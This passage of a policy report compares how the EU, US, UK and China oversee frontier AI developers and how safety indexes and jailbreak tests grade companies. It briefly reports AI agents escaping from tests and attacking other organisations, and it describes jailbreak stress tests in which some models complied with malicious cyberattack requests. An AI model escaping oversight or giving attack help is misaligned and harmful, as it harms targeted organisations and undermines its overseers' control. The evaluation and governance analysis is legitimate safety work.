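| Cyberspace Administration of China | Can refuse or take down a public service | Tests models before public launch | Unclear | Takedown; prosecutors can also bring criminal charges |
| China AI Safety and Development Association | None | None of its own | A network of existing institutions | None |

### The European AI Office

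The AI Act's rules on general-purpose models applied for a year before anyone could punish a developer for breaking them. Since 2 August 2026, the AI Office has been able to demand documents, get access to models, order a developer to reduce a risk and impose fines, according to WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act enforcement phase begins* (2026). A developer can also be fined for withholding information or refusing access to a model, according to tportal's *Bruxelles povlači kočnicu najmoćnijim tvrtkama*.

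Until then, the Commission had depended on companies' goodwill. In May, OpenAI offered it access to GPT-5.5 Cyber, but Anthropic had made no such offer for its Mythos model after four or five meetings, according to The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic*. By 10 September, the EU's cybersecurity agency was testing Mythos 5, as AFP's *EU's cybersecurity agency tests Mythos AI model after Anthropic grants access* (2026) reported. The new powers may have helped the EU get access, but the two sides had been negotiating for months. The Commission is also building its own secure test environments, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026).

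Staffing is the Office's main weakness. About 35 people supervise the most capable models, according to Dagens PS's *EU blir världens AI-polis*, while Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, gives 36 and tportal 37. AP's *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking* (2026) mentions an additional 38, but the number is so close to the others that it may refer to the same team. If a dozen developers fall under the strictest rules, there are about three officials for each. EU pay scales make it hard to compete with AI companies for staff, and the unit had no permanent head from mid-2024 to the end of 2025. A study cited in Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* recommends at least 160 people for this work by 2030. Until then, the Office can draw on a panel of 60 independent experts, according to the European Commission's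 *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026).

According to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, the Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives the date as 29 August, but Mätzler's firm represents developers before the Office and is more likely to have seen the letters. In one set of requests, the Office asked developers of advanced models about security, outside evaluators and monitoring after release. It sent the other set to more than 30 companies that hadn't published summaries of their training data. The news site Arab48 reported that Chinese companies were among the recipients, but it isn't clear which set they received.

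On 6 November, the Office asked OpenAI and Anthropic further questions about AI agents that had escaped from tests and attacked other organisations. Henna Virkkunen, the technology commissioner, said that the companies had filed incident reports but that the Commission had learned of some cases from the press, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). She still wanted to know how many incidents had occurred and which had affected Europe. The Commission received the companies' replies on 24 November and had imposed no sanction when KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic* appeared in December.

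Unnamed sources cited in Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* expected the Commission to open formal proceedings in December or January, while a spokesperson said that it had only sent requests for information. Some lawyers think the AI Act doesn't cover models that are still in testing. A Commission official quoted in Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* agrees, but argues that the act applies once a model leaves its test environment and affects the EU market. On that reading, a developer could run careless tests without breaking the law as long as nothing escaped. Article 55 gives the Commission a better argument because, according to KultureGeek, it also requires developers to assess and reduce risks that arise during development.

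Before the powers took effect, a policy researcher at the campaign group SaferAI told Soares (2026), in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*, that the first three to six months would probably set the tone for years. Four months in, the Commission has sent letters, and it needs the answers to build a case. It has been willing to punish American companies elsewhere, for instance by fining Google €890 million in July under a competition law. President Trump responded by accusing the EU of "robbing" American companies, and the threat of retaliation gives the Commission a reason to hesitate over a second large fine.

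### The American and British testers

CAISI is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), in line with a September order directing federal agencies to use "Super Intelligence" instead of "Artificial Intelligence".

Published figures for the American centre's budget differ because some include a loan. Congress gives the centre $10 million a year. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* adds half of a two-year, $10 million loan from a federal technology fund, for a total of $15 million. Britain's AI Security Institute puts its own funding at £66 million per financial year, or nearly $90 million at about $1.35 to the pound. Mint's *AI oversight* gives the same figure in pounds. The British institute has roughly six times as much money as the American centre, or nearly nine times without the loan, and more than three times the staff.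 In October 2026 the British government promised the institute a further £120 million, according to AFP's *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*.

The funding seems to produce results. Transformer points out that the official reports on GPT-5.6, Mythos 5 and Fable 5 list several vulnerabilities found by the British institute and none found by the American centre. But neither body can force a developer to hand over a model or fix what the testers find. In September, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) described reports that the British institute would not get the two companies' new models. It was the second time in a month that Anthropic had declined to submit one. Britain is setting up a £40 million National Agentic Security Unit to investigate incidents involving rogue agents, according to Professional Security's *Budget comments*, but this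 funding alone won't give its investigators a right to enter a company or read its logs.

The American centre has problems besides money. In April, the White House removed its new director, a former Anthropic researcher, after four days. His successor resigned within months, and the head of the centre's parent institute now runs it as acting director, according to AP's *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026). Transformer reports that the administration stopped the centre from publishing its model assessments in June. The centre's joint assessment of Kimi K3 with the British institute still came out afterwards, so the halt may have applied mainly to American models and not to those of foreign competitors.

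In October, the administration planned for three of the centre's senior officials to report to the White House, according to CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*. Critics told AP that this could lead officials to alter or suppress findings that the industry dislikes. Others argued that it would give the centre more influence, and possibly more money. The change could do both, since testers with access to the president's advisers can affect decisions but find it harder to contradict those advisers in public.

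The proposed AI Security and Innovation Act would write the centre's role into law and raise its budget to $20 million. That would make it harder for a White House to sideline the centre, but developers would still be free to ignore it.

The Super Intelligence Force has no regulatory power either. President Trump set it up in October under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. The force has 120 days to recommend a federal response to AI risks and is reviewing how companies report breaches and hacks, according to TechRadar's *Elon Musk is renaming SpaceXAI to match Trump's new ‘Super Intelligence Force’*. An agency or Congress would have to adopt any binding rule it proposes.

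### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. Three days later the Commerce Department barred all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, from using them. Hogue-Spears writes in *China’s “Mythos moment” is coming. Its release gate is already built* that Anthropic suspended both models for everyone because it couldn't check users' nationality in real time. The controls lasted 18 days. Mythos 5 returned first, for approved American organisations, and Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July.

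This shows that the US government can stop a frontier model without a frontier AI law. It acted within days, while the Commission took months to ask its questions. But other developers could learn little from the order about which precautions would have prevented it. The order restricted users by nationality, so its terms would still have allowed an American criminal to use the models.

Technical evidence also seems to have played only a small part. CAISI apparently tested the model a few days before the suspension, and its director reportedly received a briefing on the model's capabilities, but Transformer attributes the outcome to a struggle for influence among presidential advisers, cabinet members and business leaders. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and White House Chief of Staff Susie Wiles pressed the Commerce Department to work with Anthropic on restoring access. A developer who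 wanted to avoid the same treatment might reasonably conclude that it needs to lobby the government as well as work on safety.

The order may have affected other companies too. On 26 June, while the controls were still in force, OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 to trusted partners at the government's request. It released the model broadly on 9 July after more testing. A White House official said OpenAI had not needed permission, which was formally true, but the request was difficult to refuse because the government had just shut down a competitor's product.

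### State prosecutors and the FTC

State attorneys general have clearer powers than the federal testers, but can impose much smaller penalties than Brussels can. Only California's law, SB 53, was in force in 2026. Virkkunen said in November that several US states were investigating the summer's incidents. She didn't name the states or the laws they were using, so it is unclear whether anyone has used SB 53. A prosecutor using it would also be limited by its narrow definition of a safety incident, which leaves out many escapes that injure nobody.

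The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer-protection law, has opened an investigation too. An official confirmed to Reuters in September that it covered Anthropic, OpenAI and other developers. The FTC usually argues that a company misled its customers or treated them unfairly, so the agency may find it easier to punish a company for a false claim about safety than for a weak test it described honestly.

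### Chinese regulators

The CAC can refuse a filing, and it can take down a public service that has not completed one. Yin, Deng and colleagues (2026), lawyers at a Chinese firm, write in *Cybersecurity 2026* that takedowns are most likely when an unfiled service has many users or produces illegal content. App stores must check that a service complies before listing it, which saves the CAC much of the work of finding offenders. The authorities are also prosecuting the founder of the companion chatbot Alien Chat over pornographic text it produced.

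These penalties are tougher than anything a Western regulator has imposed on an individual AI developer, but they concern content and missing paperwork. The binding rules give the CAC little basis for punishing a company that never tested whether its model would help with weapons.

It is hard to tell how often the CAC refuses a filing. Hogue-Spears reports that 346 services had successfully filed by April 2025, but that count leaves out companies that the CAC turned away or that gave up. Approval can be quick for a prepared company. Baidu opened its Ernie Bot chatbot to the public 16 days after the filing rules took effect in August 2023.

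Other ministries also have powers. In April 2026, the state planning commission ordered Meta to undo its purchase of Manus, a company that makes AI agents, after a national-security review. Lizzi Lee and Simon Hedlin argue in the Slovenian newspaper Delo that spreading powers across ministries is a weakness. They write that some ministries lack the skills to assess a frontier model, while many of the best experts work at private institutes that can't demand access to one. Officials from the CAC and the planning commission have visited developers to discuss limiting the release of the most advanced models. So far, China has no central body with both the technical staff and the authority to examine these models.

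The China AI Safety and Development Association, launched in February 2025 as China's counterpart to the British and American institutes, was not designed to fill that gap. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) describes it as a coalition that mainly represents China abroad and advises the government. Some of its members, including Shanghai AI Laboratory and CAICT, test models, but in mid-2025 the association itself did not, and developers had no duty to answer its questions. Its leaders credibly claimed government support, though the exact relationship was unclear.

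### When a fine deters

Suppose Larch has an annual turnover of €40 billion and could release a model a month earlier by skipping a legally required test. The largest European fine it could face is 3% of turnover, or €1.2 billion. If Larch cares only about money, the fine deters it when the chance of being caught times the fine exceeds the gain from skipping the test.

One month's revenue is about €3.3 billion. If Larch stood to gain that much by skipping the test, it would skip it even if it were certain to pay the maximum fine. The comparison is the same for any company with annual revenue of at least €500 million, because 3% of a year's revenue is always about 11 days' worth. Below that threshold, the flat maximum of €15 million takes a larger share of revenue.

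But a month's revenue greatly overstates the gain. Larch would have kept selling its older models that month, so only the extra sales from the new model count, and Larch has to pay for the computing power to serve them. Some customers would have bought the new model a month later anyway. If the new model adds 10% to revenue and half of the increase goes on costs, the gain is about €170 million. A €1.2 billion fine then deters Larch if the chance of having to pay it is above about 14%.

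That chance depends on whether the Commission can detect the violation, prove its case and survive an appeal, and whether it is willing to antagonise the US government. Even then, it may impose less than the maximum penalty. With about 35 people supervising all frontier development, it is not clear that the chance would reach 14% for a test that Larch skipped in private. The gain could also be much larger than in the example. If being first would win Larch a lasting lead, as in the race models, a month could be worth more than a month's revenue.

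California's maximum fine is $1 million per violation, which Larch earns in less than 15 minutes. Even if Larch were certain to be caught, a prosecutor would have to prove more than 150 separate violations to cancel out a gain of €170 million. Any deterrent effect therefore has to come from bad publicity, worried customers and possible lawsuits.

Losing access to a market can cost more than a fine. Suppose Larch earns 20% of its revenue in Europe and again keeps half after costs. A complete ban would cost it about €330 million a month, and the total would exceed the maximum fine in less than four months. Unlike a fine, the loss would keep growing until Larch complied. Customers may also leave for good. After the Fable 5 suspension, Hogue-Spears advised companies to keep a second AI provider ready, and some companies that switch in an emergency will stay with the new provider.

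A ban also hurts the businesses that rely on the model, so a regulator will be reluctant to impose one for a missing document. The threat of a ban is credible mainly when the danger is serious. China's filing requirement partly avoids this problem because it applies before anyone depends on the service, and because an unfiled public chatbot is easy to spot. But a test skipped inside a company is as hard to detect in China as anywhere else. Hiring more inspectors may therefore deter violations more than raising the maximum fine would, especially if the inspectors can see what happens inside a company before it releases a model.

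### Auditors and embedded evaluators

Private checkers could provide some of that visibility. An auditor visits periodically and compares a developer's conduct with a set of rules, as Illinois will require from 2028. The White House Accord also calls for an external auditor, but AP notes that the administration hasn't explained how it will monitor compliance. In both cases the developer picks and pays the auditor, which gives the auditor a reason to be lenient, especially if the audit firm also sells the developer consulting services.

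Lee and Hedlin propose that an industry association or a government agency choose and pay the auditors. A government agency would be the better choice, since an association depends on the developers being audited for its funding. The draft Great American AI Act would have the American testing centre license auditors and require developers to use a licensed one. Licensing can keep out incompetent firms, but a developer can still look for the most lenient licensed auditor. According to Transformer, the draft also doesn't require developers to follow an auditor's recommendations.

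Embedded evaluators work inside the company and can see problems as they develop. In October, Anthropic gave six employees of METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, office space, company hardware and access similar to what its own risk-assessment teams have. They can't access customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings, but it can require narrowly defined redactions. METR can publicly object to a redaction without revealing what it covers.

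This is more access than any safety law in the table guarantees to an outsider. It should also improve evaluations of agents. Sayash Kapoor, who studies how to test them, told AP that checking only an agent's final result can miss a serious mistake along the way. Someone with access to a company's internal systems is more likely to see the intermediate steps.

Anthropic plans three tiers of access for its evaluators, with METR in the highest. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit in the lowest tier, is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report and needs Anthropic's approval to publish. A favourable review from SecureBio is therefore weaker evidence than one from METR, even if both are equally competent, because Anthropic could have stopped SecureBio from publishing an unfavourable one.

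Punto Informatico's *Anthropic sceglie METR per la valutazione dei modelli Claude* reports that evaluators must be financially independent of the company and may not, for example, hold its shares or take its funding. That removes the auditor's financial conflict of interest, but METR's staff still have a reason to avoid unnecessary quarrels, because their work depends on access that Anthropic granted voluntarily and can restrict or end. People who share an office with a company's engineers may also come to see problems as the engineers do. Reuters reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what outside reviewers could publish, although Anthropic became more open as the talks went on.

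Public challenges to redactions offer some protection, because a company that hides too much will attract suspicion. But they work only while the evaluator is willing to risk losing its access. A law could reduce that risk by giving qualified evaluators a right to keep their access for a fixed term and to send their unredacted findings to a regulator. The regulator would then learn about a skipped test from evaluators who had worked inside the company. This would make detection more likely, at far lower cost than hiring enough officials to inspect every developer.

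## Grades given by experts to developers and countries

Few outsiders can see what happens inside a frontier developer, so experts who compare developers mostly rely on what the companies publish. In the most detailed comparison, American companies get clearly higher grades than Chinese ones on average, but the American company xAI ranks below two Chinese ones. The grades are good evidence of what each company has documented and weaker evidence of how carefully it works.

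### The AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) comes out twice a year. The institute is a non-profit that works to reduce large-scale risks from new technologies. Its July 2026 edition covers nine companies and uses 37 indicators in six domains:

- risk assessment: tests for dangerous capabilities, including tests by outsiders;
- current harms: scores on safety benchmarks, past incidents, privacy, labelling of AI content and military use;
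- safety frameworks;
- existential safety: plans and research for controlling systems that match or exceed human abilities;
- governance and accountability: legal structure and protection for whistleblowers;
- information sharing: disclosure, voluntary pledges and positions on regulation.

The institute's staff collected public evidence up to 3 June 2026 and sent each company a 35-question survey. Seven outside experts in machine learning and AI governance then graded the companies, with each expert grading the domains they knew best. The institute averaged the grades within each domain and then averaged the six domain scores. An A is worth 4 points, a C is worth 2 and an F is worth 0, and a plus or minus changes the score by about 0.3.

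| | Score | Grade (Dec. 2025) | Risk assessment | Current harms | Safety frameworks | Existential safety | Governance | Information sharing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | C+ (C+) | C+ | B- | B- | D+ | B | B+ |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | C (C+) | C+ | C | C+ | D+ | C | B- |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | C (C) | C+ | C | C | D | C- | B- |
| Meta | 1.32 | D+ (D) | D+ | D- | C- | F | D+ | D+ |
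| Z.ai | 0.88 | D- (D) | F | C- | D- | F | F | D |
| Alibaba | 0.87 | D- (D-) | F | C- | D- | F | D- | D |
| xAI | 0.65 | F (D) | D- | F | D | F | F | D |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | F (D) | F | D- | F | F | F | D- |
| Mistral | 0.33 | F (not graded) | F | F | F | F | F | D- |

Developers at the top of the table published more evidence of risk assessment than those at the bottom. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta all published tests of whether their models could help with biological weapons, cyberattacks and AI research, and all gave outsiders access to the models before release. xAI published a less extensive set of tests, with none on AI research. DeepSeek, Alibaba and Mistral published no such tests for the models under review, and Z.ai told the institute that it had commissioned no outside testing before release.

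The leading companies also have gaps. None of the nine companies reported an independent review of its safety evaluations, and none reported a human uplift trial for its current flagship model. These trials measure whether people do a dangerous task better with the model's help. Anthropic had run them for the previous version, Claude Opus 4.6. OpenAI said that its staff were already using GPT-5.5 widely when outsiders finished testing it, whereas Meta said that outside tests of its Muse Spark model came before wide internal use.

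Because of the June cut-off, the reviewers graded Anthropic on Opus 4.7 and Z.ai on GLM-5. They had no evidence on later events, including the suspension of Fable 5, the summer's escapes by AI agents, and Z.ai's decision to delay releasing the weights of GLM-5.3.

### American and Chinese companies compared

The five American companies average 1.78 and the three Chinese companies 0.74, a difference of about one letter grade. Of the 56 possible groups of three among these eight companies, only three have an average of 0.74 or lower. The gap is therefore unlikely to be a coincidence, although the sample is small and not random.

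The spread among American companies is about twice as large as the gap between the two countries. Anthropic scores 2.01 points higher than xAI. A customer or regulator could therefore infer little about a company's score just from knowing that it is American.

The institute concludes that inadequate safety is a global problem rather than a regional one, because one American, one Chinese and one European company failed. This is a fair warning that no country's developers are safe enough, but it summarises the grades less well, since the four best companies are all American and no Chinese company got more than a D-. Mistral is the only European company in the index, so its last place is weak evidence about European developers in general. Whether strict European law should have prevented that result is a separate question.

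The national gap also varies widely by domain. In current harms, the letter grades convert to averages of about 1.5 for the American companies and 1.4 for the Chinese ones. Across the other five domains, the averages are roughly 1.8 and 0.6. The Chinese companies are thus close to the American ones on ordinary product safety but far behind on documented precautions against catastrophe.

The current harms domain also explains why xAI ranks below Z.ai and Alibaba. The reviewers failed xAI in that domain partly because of reports that its Grok chatbot had generated sexual images of children. Without that domain, all three companies would score between 0.6 and 0.8, and the letter grades are too coarse to rank them. xAI, the weakest American company, is therefore about level with the best Chinese companies on the precautions that matter most for catastrophic risk.

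Meta's grade rose from December 2025, while grades fell for two of the five American companies (OpenAI and xAI) and two of the three Chinese ones (Z.ai and DeepSeek). The institute had also added indicators on major incidents and military use to the current harms category, and one new reviewer had joined the panel. Some grades may have fallen because of these changes rather than because the companies became less careful. OpenAI missed keeping its C+ by 0.02 points, a difference too small to be meaningful.

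The reviewers also graded every company against the same fixed standards, whatever its size or location, and made no allowance for Chinese models being several months behind. Adjusting the index for capability might narrow the gap but probably wouldn't close it, because a developer has to test its model to know that it is harmless, and the Chinese companies published hardly any tests.

### Credit for what Chinese law requires

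The institute tried to avoid judging Chinese companies by American norms. It gave reviewers the evidence for each domain and a summary of the relevant Chinese law, along with the European Code of Practice and the American state laws. The institute points out that Chinese companies may make fewer voluntary promises because they expect the government to set the rules.

Labelling of AI-generated content is the clearest case in which Chinese companies got credit for obeying the law. The evidence for Western companies describes what each one has built. Google DeepMind marks text and images with a hidden pattern, OpenAI adds removable data to image files, and the institute found no text watermark from Anthropic. DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba share a single "yes", which rests on the national labelling standard and the government's efforts to enforce it. This shows that the three companies are required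 to label content, but not whether they do. The government has also acted against companies that ignored the standard, so compliance is not universal.

The existence of a privacy rule does not guarantee that developers follow it. China's 2023 generative AI measures forbid providers to collect unnecessary personal information, but a Chinese cybersecurity authority found in 2025 that Z.ai's chatbot had collected more personal information than its users had authorised. The institute also gave the reviewers this finding.

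Chinese companies could get no such help in risk assessment. According to the summary given to reviewers, no binding national rule in China dealt explicitly with frontier risks. A draft standard from Shanghai comes closest. It lists weapons, deception and self-replication among the dangerous capabilities of large models, but requires tests only for help with cyberattacks. A Shenzhen regulation requires risk assessments for high-risk AI, but it doesn't apply to DeepSeek, Z.ai or Alibaba, which are based elsewhere. All three got an F for risk assessment.

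The Future of Life Institute says the ratings of all three companies largely reflect Chinese regulation rather than their own leadership on safety. It advises them to do more of their own research and quotes the panel's view that leaving existential safety entirely to the government amounts to "complete passivity".

This criticism is only partly right. A label required by law protects the public as well as a voluntary one, and a company cannot drop it when a competitor catches up. Chinese companies cannot weaken their legal duties the way several American companies weakened their voluntary pledges to pause development. But Chinese law does not require some precautions, including testing whether a model can help someone make a pathogen, and a company that does only what the law requires will not take them. The criticism is therefore justified for the risks that matter most here.

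The reviewers may also have had little to say about the individual companies. The institute gives Z.ai, Alibaba and DeepSeek the same three recommendations, word for word. It does credit Z.ai with some safety research, a system for responding to incidents and measures against risks from internal use, and it credits Alibaba with openness about its models' misbehaviour. It lists no progress for DeepSeek.

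### What grades based on disclosure miss

By a rough count, 16 of the 37 indicators mainly reward a company for publishing a document, signing a pledge or taking a public position. They include all ten on information sharing and all four on safety frameworks. Publishing has some value in itself, because rivals who can see that a company is careful have less reason to skip precautions, but it is easier to publish a precaution than to carry it out.

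Suppose Larch, the invented American developer, runs a few easy tests and describes them in a 200-page report. Its Chinese rival Alder runs much harder tests and publishes nothing. Good reviewers would notice some of the weaknesses in Larch's report and lower Larch's grade, but they would still have to fail Alder because they would have no evidence that its tests took place.

DeepSeek may do more safety testing than it discloses, since it has reportedly run unpublished tests for hacking and self-replication. The reviewers' evidence on its V4 model includes no dangerous-capability tests. An F in risk assessment is reasonable given its public record, but nobody outside the company can say whether that grade fits the work it has actually done.

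Whether a test counts can also depend heavily on how a company writes it up. Anthropic and Z.ai both reported results on CyberGym, a benchmark that measures whether a model can find vulnerabilities in real software. The institute listed Anthropic's result as part of a cyber risk assessment, but noted that Z.ai's was unrelated to risk assessment because Z.ai had presented it as a measure of ability. The distinction is defensible, since a test is a precaution only if the developer would act on a bad result.

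The Future of Life Institute says it can't assess how much companies spend on protecting model weights, because they rarely disclose it. A company with excellent security therefore gets no credit for it in its grade. The Institute also can't verify what companies say about themselves, so it has to assume their official reports are true. This means a company may get undeserved credit if it exaggerates its tests.

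Publishing a model's weights counts against a company under the indicator on protecting safeguards, but can count in its favour under the privacy indicator, which considers whether customers can run the model on their own computers.

#### Silence and the survey

Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Z.ai answered the survey. Alibaba, xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral did not, and they ranked in the last four places. Companies that answered averaged 1.83 and those that didn't averaged 0.58, a bigger gap than the one between America and China.

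Not answering the survey can lower a company's grade because taking part is itself an indicator and the answers supply evidence for other domains. Google DeepMind and Meta, for example, shared details of their whistleblower arrangements that they hadn't fully published. But the survey probably explains only a small part of the difference in grades, because companies with good practices also have more reason to describe them. Z.ai answered and scored 0.88, while Alibaba didn't answer and scored 0.87. In risk assessment, Z.ai admitted to having no outside testing and got the same F as the companies that didn't answer.

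#### The reviewers' discretion

Reviewers could decide how much weight to give each indicator within a domain. One could fail a company for a single terrible incident while another gave more weight to benchmark scores. This lets experts use their judgement, but the institute keeps individual grades confidential, so readers can't tell whether a C reflects agreement or an average of an A and an F.

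If four reviewers grade a domain and one of them changes a C to a D, the company's score falls by 0.25 in that domain and by about 0.04 overall. One single-grade increase would lift Anthropic to a B- or OpenAI to a C+, or reverse the order of Z.ai and Alibaba. xAI would need about six to draw level with Z.ai. The national gap of 1.04 is far too large for one unusual reviewer to explain, though a view shared by most of the panel could have a bigger effect. Six of the seven reviewers work in North America or Britain, and the other, Yi Zeng, works in China.

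#### The publisher's own aims

The institute's views about how companies should behave influence what it measures. One indicator is whether a company has endorsed an October 2025 statement in favour of prohibiting superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe. The institute also urges companies to restore their promises to pause. Some reviewers are also campaigners. Sneha Revanur founded Encode, a youth organisation that advocates AI regulation. David Krueger, another reviewer, calls the companies' lack of progress towards credible safety plans "scandalous" on the Future of Life Institute's website.

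An organisation that wants AI companies to change has a reason to grade all of them harshly, but that would lower every score without necessarily changing the gap between countries. The index also gives companies credit for discussing extinction and loss of control in public, which may matter more because American companies do so more often. But the national gap in existential safety is only about 0.7 by the letter grades, less than the overall gap, so removing that domain would not narrow the difference. Removing information sharing would leave a gap of about one point. The choice of domains therefore doesn't explain much of the national difference, although the grades in nearly all of them rely on public evidence.

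### SaferAI's ratings of safety frameworks

SaferAI, a research non-profit that specialises in risk management, rates companies on their published safety frameworks and updated its ratings in July 2026. The ratings cover how a company looks for risks, whether it translates its risk tolerance into measurable thresholds, what safeguards it will apply, and who inside the company is responsible.

These ratings are not an independent check on the index. The institute's reviewers chose the grades themselves, but the institute used SaferAI's indicators for its domain on safety frameworks and drew on SaferAI's evidence. If the two agree about a company, it may be because they relied on the same evidence.

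All five American companies in the index have published a framework, and none of the three Chinese companies has. This national difference doesn't depend on a grader's judgement. The Chinese companies may have internal rules, but outsiders have no thresholds to hold them to.

A safety framework has little value if it doesn't constrain the company's decisions. The reviewers thought xAI's thresholds were effectively non-binding because no procedure connected them to decisions about release. They gave xAI a D, one step above the D- of Z.ai and Alibaba, which had safety teams but no framework. They criticised better frameworks on similar grounds, noting that OpenAI's leadership can override its safety advisers and that it is unclear who at Google DeepMind could stop a release without the executives' agreement. Few frameworks contain numerical thresholds, so outsiders often can't tell what result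 would trigger stronger safeguards. A framework's rating also can't show whether the company follows it.

### A Chinese-led assessment of 24 countries

The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) assesses governments' readiness and some company practices. It was published in November and covers 24 countries, including China, the United States, Britain, France, Germany, Italy, Japan and South Korea. Researchers searched public sources to answer 130 yes-or-no questions about each country, using information up to 31 August 2026. They used the answers to place each country in one of five tiers, from S (highest) to D, on each of 22 indicators. They describe a country in tier S or A as having "relatively stable arrangements".

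| Indicator | Countries in tier S or A | Minimum for tier A |
|---|---|---|
| Standard-setting | 16 | National AI standards, full participation in the international standards committee, and one further element such as a certification scheme |
| Safety research | 11 | A national research body or programme, dedicated funding or an official method for assessing risk, and a published report since 2024 |
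| Incident reporting | 6 | An official channel, a legal duty to report, and a public record of officials handling a specific incident |
| Deployment control | 5 | Arrangements for suspending or withdrawing a system and a record of having done so, plus either compulsory approval or filing, or compulsory risk reduction with published test records |

Countries seem to be much better at writing standards than at controlling AI systems or learning from their failures, but part of the difference comes from the criteria. A country can count an international standard that it copied word for word as a national one. For incident reporting and deployment control, it must show that officials have acted, and an unused law doesn't count. The two low figures are therefore more informative than the high one, because they are closer to what countries do in practice.

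Because the researchers require public records, they can also miss real activity. California keeps its incident reports confidential, so officials there could have handled several by August without leaving a public record. The World Internet Conference acknowledges that a missing record doesn't mean a country has no such arrangement.

The assessment gives no country an overall score or rank, so it doesn't show whether China or the United States is ahead. In its comparison of income groups, the 13 high-income countries are better prepared overall than the eight upper-middle-income countries, which include China. But that second group's average, which also covers Brazil, Indonesia and South Africa, is a poor guide to China because China has far more AI companies and rules than most of the group.

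The criteria have another limitation when applied to what is known about China. On a plain reading, China's filing rules and takedowns satisfy the main conditions for tier A on deployment control, even though the filing tests barely cover weapons or loss of control. A country could therefore do well on this indicator by removing chatbots that produce pornography, without checking whether a model can help someone build a weapon. The United States could count the suspension of Fable 5 as an actual restriction, but it had no compulsory approval or filing for frontier models, so it would need to qualify through compulsory risk reduction.

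The top tier for laws similarly favours countries with binding AI rules. It requires, among other things, AI-specific rules across sectors, legal duties for general-purpose or generative models, and rules on AI-generated content. China and the European Union have all of these. The tier is harder to reach for a country that relies on voluntary federal agreements and a few state laws. The Future of Life Institute's index, by contrast, favours American companies because it gives credit for voluntary disclosures, which are common in America.

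Chinese institutions dominate the project. The writing group comes from Renmin University, the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance, the University of Chinese Academy of Sciences and the conference itself. Contributors include the government think tank CAICT and companies such as Alibaba Cloud, Baidu, Huawei and Tencent. Foreign participants include Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of the University of Cambridge, who is one of the project's two leaders, and the British Standards Institution. The authors say that their conclusions don't represent any country's position, but a group with this membership would be unlikely to publish a severe judgement of Chinese regulators.

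The setting may also have influenced which risks the authors stress. They consider crime, unreliable information and failures in critical systems the most pressing, and say that the conditions for a catastrophe are still poorly understood. But they recommend testing for dangerous capabilities before release where the consequences could be severe and hard to reverse.

### What agreement between graders would show

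Agreement between two graders is strong evidence only if they could have made different mistakes. The people and organisations behind these grades overlap considerably. SaferAI supplied indicators and evidence to the Future of Life Institute, and two of SaferAI's staff contributed to the Chinese-led assessment. Yi Zeng reviewed the index and co-led the 24-country project.

The two large assessments also grade different things, so neither can be used to check the other's rankings. A better comparison would have a Chinese-sponsored panel grade the same nine companies, using its own indicators and reviewers. If that panel also placed Chinese companies well behind on tests for biological weapons, American bias would no longer be a good explanation for the gap. If it placed them level, readers could look for the indicators that caused the disagreement and decide which ones measure precautions.

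If both panels worked from public documents, they could agree perfectly and still both be wrong. Both would give a failing grade to a company that tested its models in secret, and the same false report could mislead both. To find those errors, a grader needs evidence that the company didn't write, such as the original test logs, an inspection of its security, or the results of running the same tests on every company's model.

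## Tests of the models themselves

A tester who runs the same test on every model doesn't have to rely on what developers publish about themselves. In such tests, the best American models usually resist misuse better than Chinese ones. But models from the same country can differ more than the national averages do. Also, in some of the best-known comparisons, the American models were tested with their developers' filters and the Chinese models without any.

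### Requests for harmful help

In a common test, testers ask a model for something it should refuse, such as help with malware, and count how often it complies. They then repeat the request with a jailbreak, a prompt designed to get past a model's refusals. In September 2025, CAISI, as the American testing centre was then called, compared three DeepSeek models with OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss and Anthropic's Opus 4. With a common jailbreak, R1-0528, the most secure of the DeepSeek models, complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models.

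The centre is part of the Commerce Department, whose secretary, Howard Lutnick, presented the results as proof that "American AI dominates, with DeepSeek trailing far behind". Under the government's AI Action Plan, the centre must also assess the state of international AI competition. An article on the law and policy site Just Security cites the results in a case for restricting Chinese models. All this gives the centre a reason to look for Chinese weaknesses, though it doesn't make the counts wrong. The centre also measured how often models repeated Chinese Communist Party narratives, which isn't evidence about catastrophic risk.

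CAISI's next detailed assessment of safeguards, *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), had more mixed results. The centre wrote 30 requests for help with cyberattacks, each with a clearly stated malicious purpose, and tried 30 public jailbreaks on each model. GLM-5.2 refused most of the requests, even with the jailbreak that worked best on it, and jailbreaks often made its answers less detailed. But it refused none of ten long tasks that involved turning a known software flaw into a working attack, so its safeguards seem to depend on the user sounding malicious.

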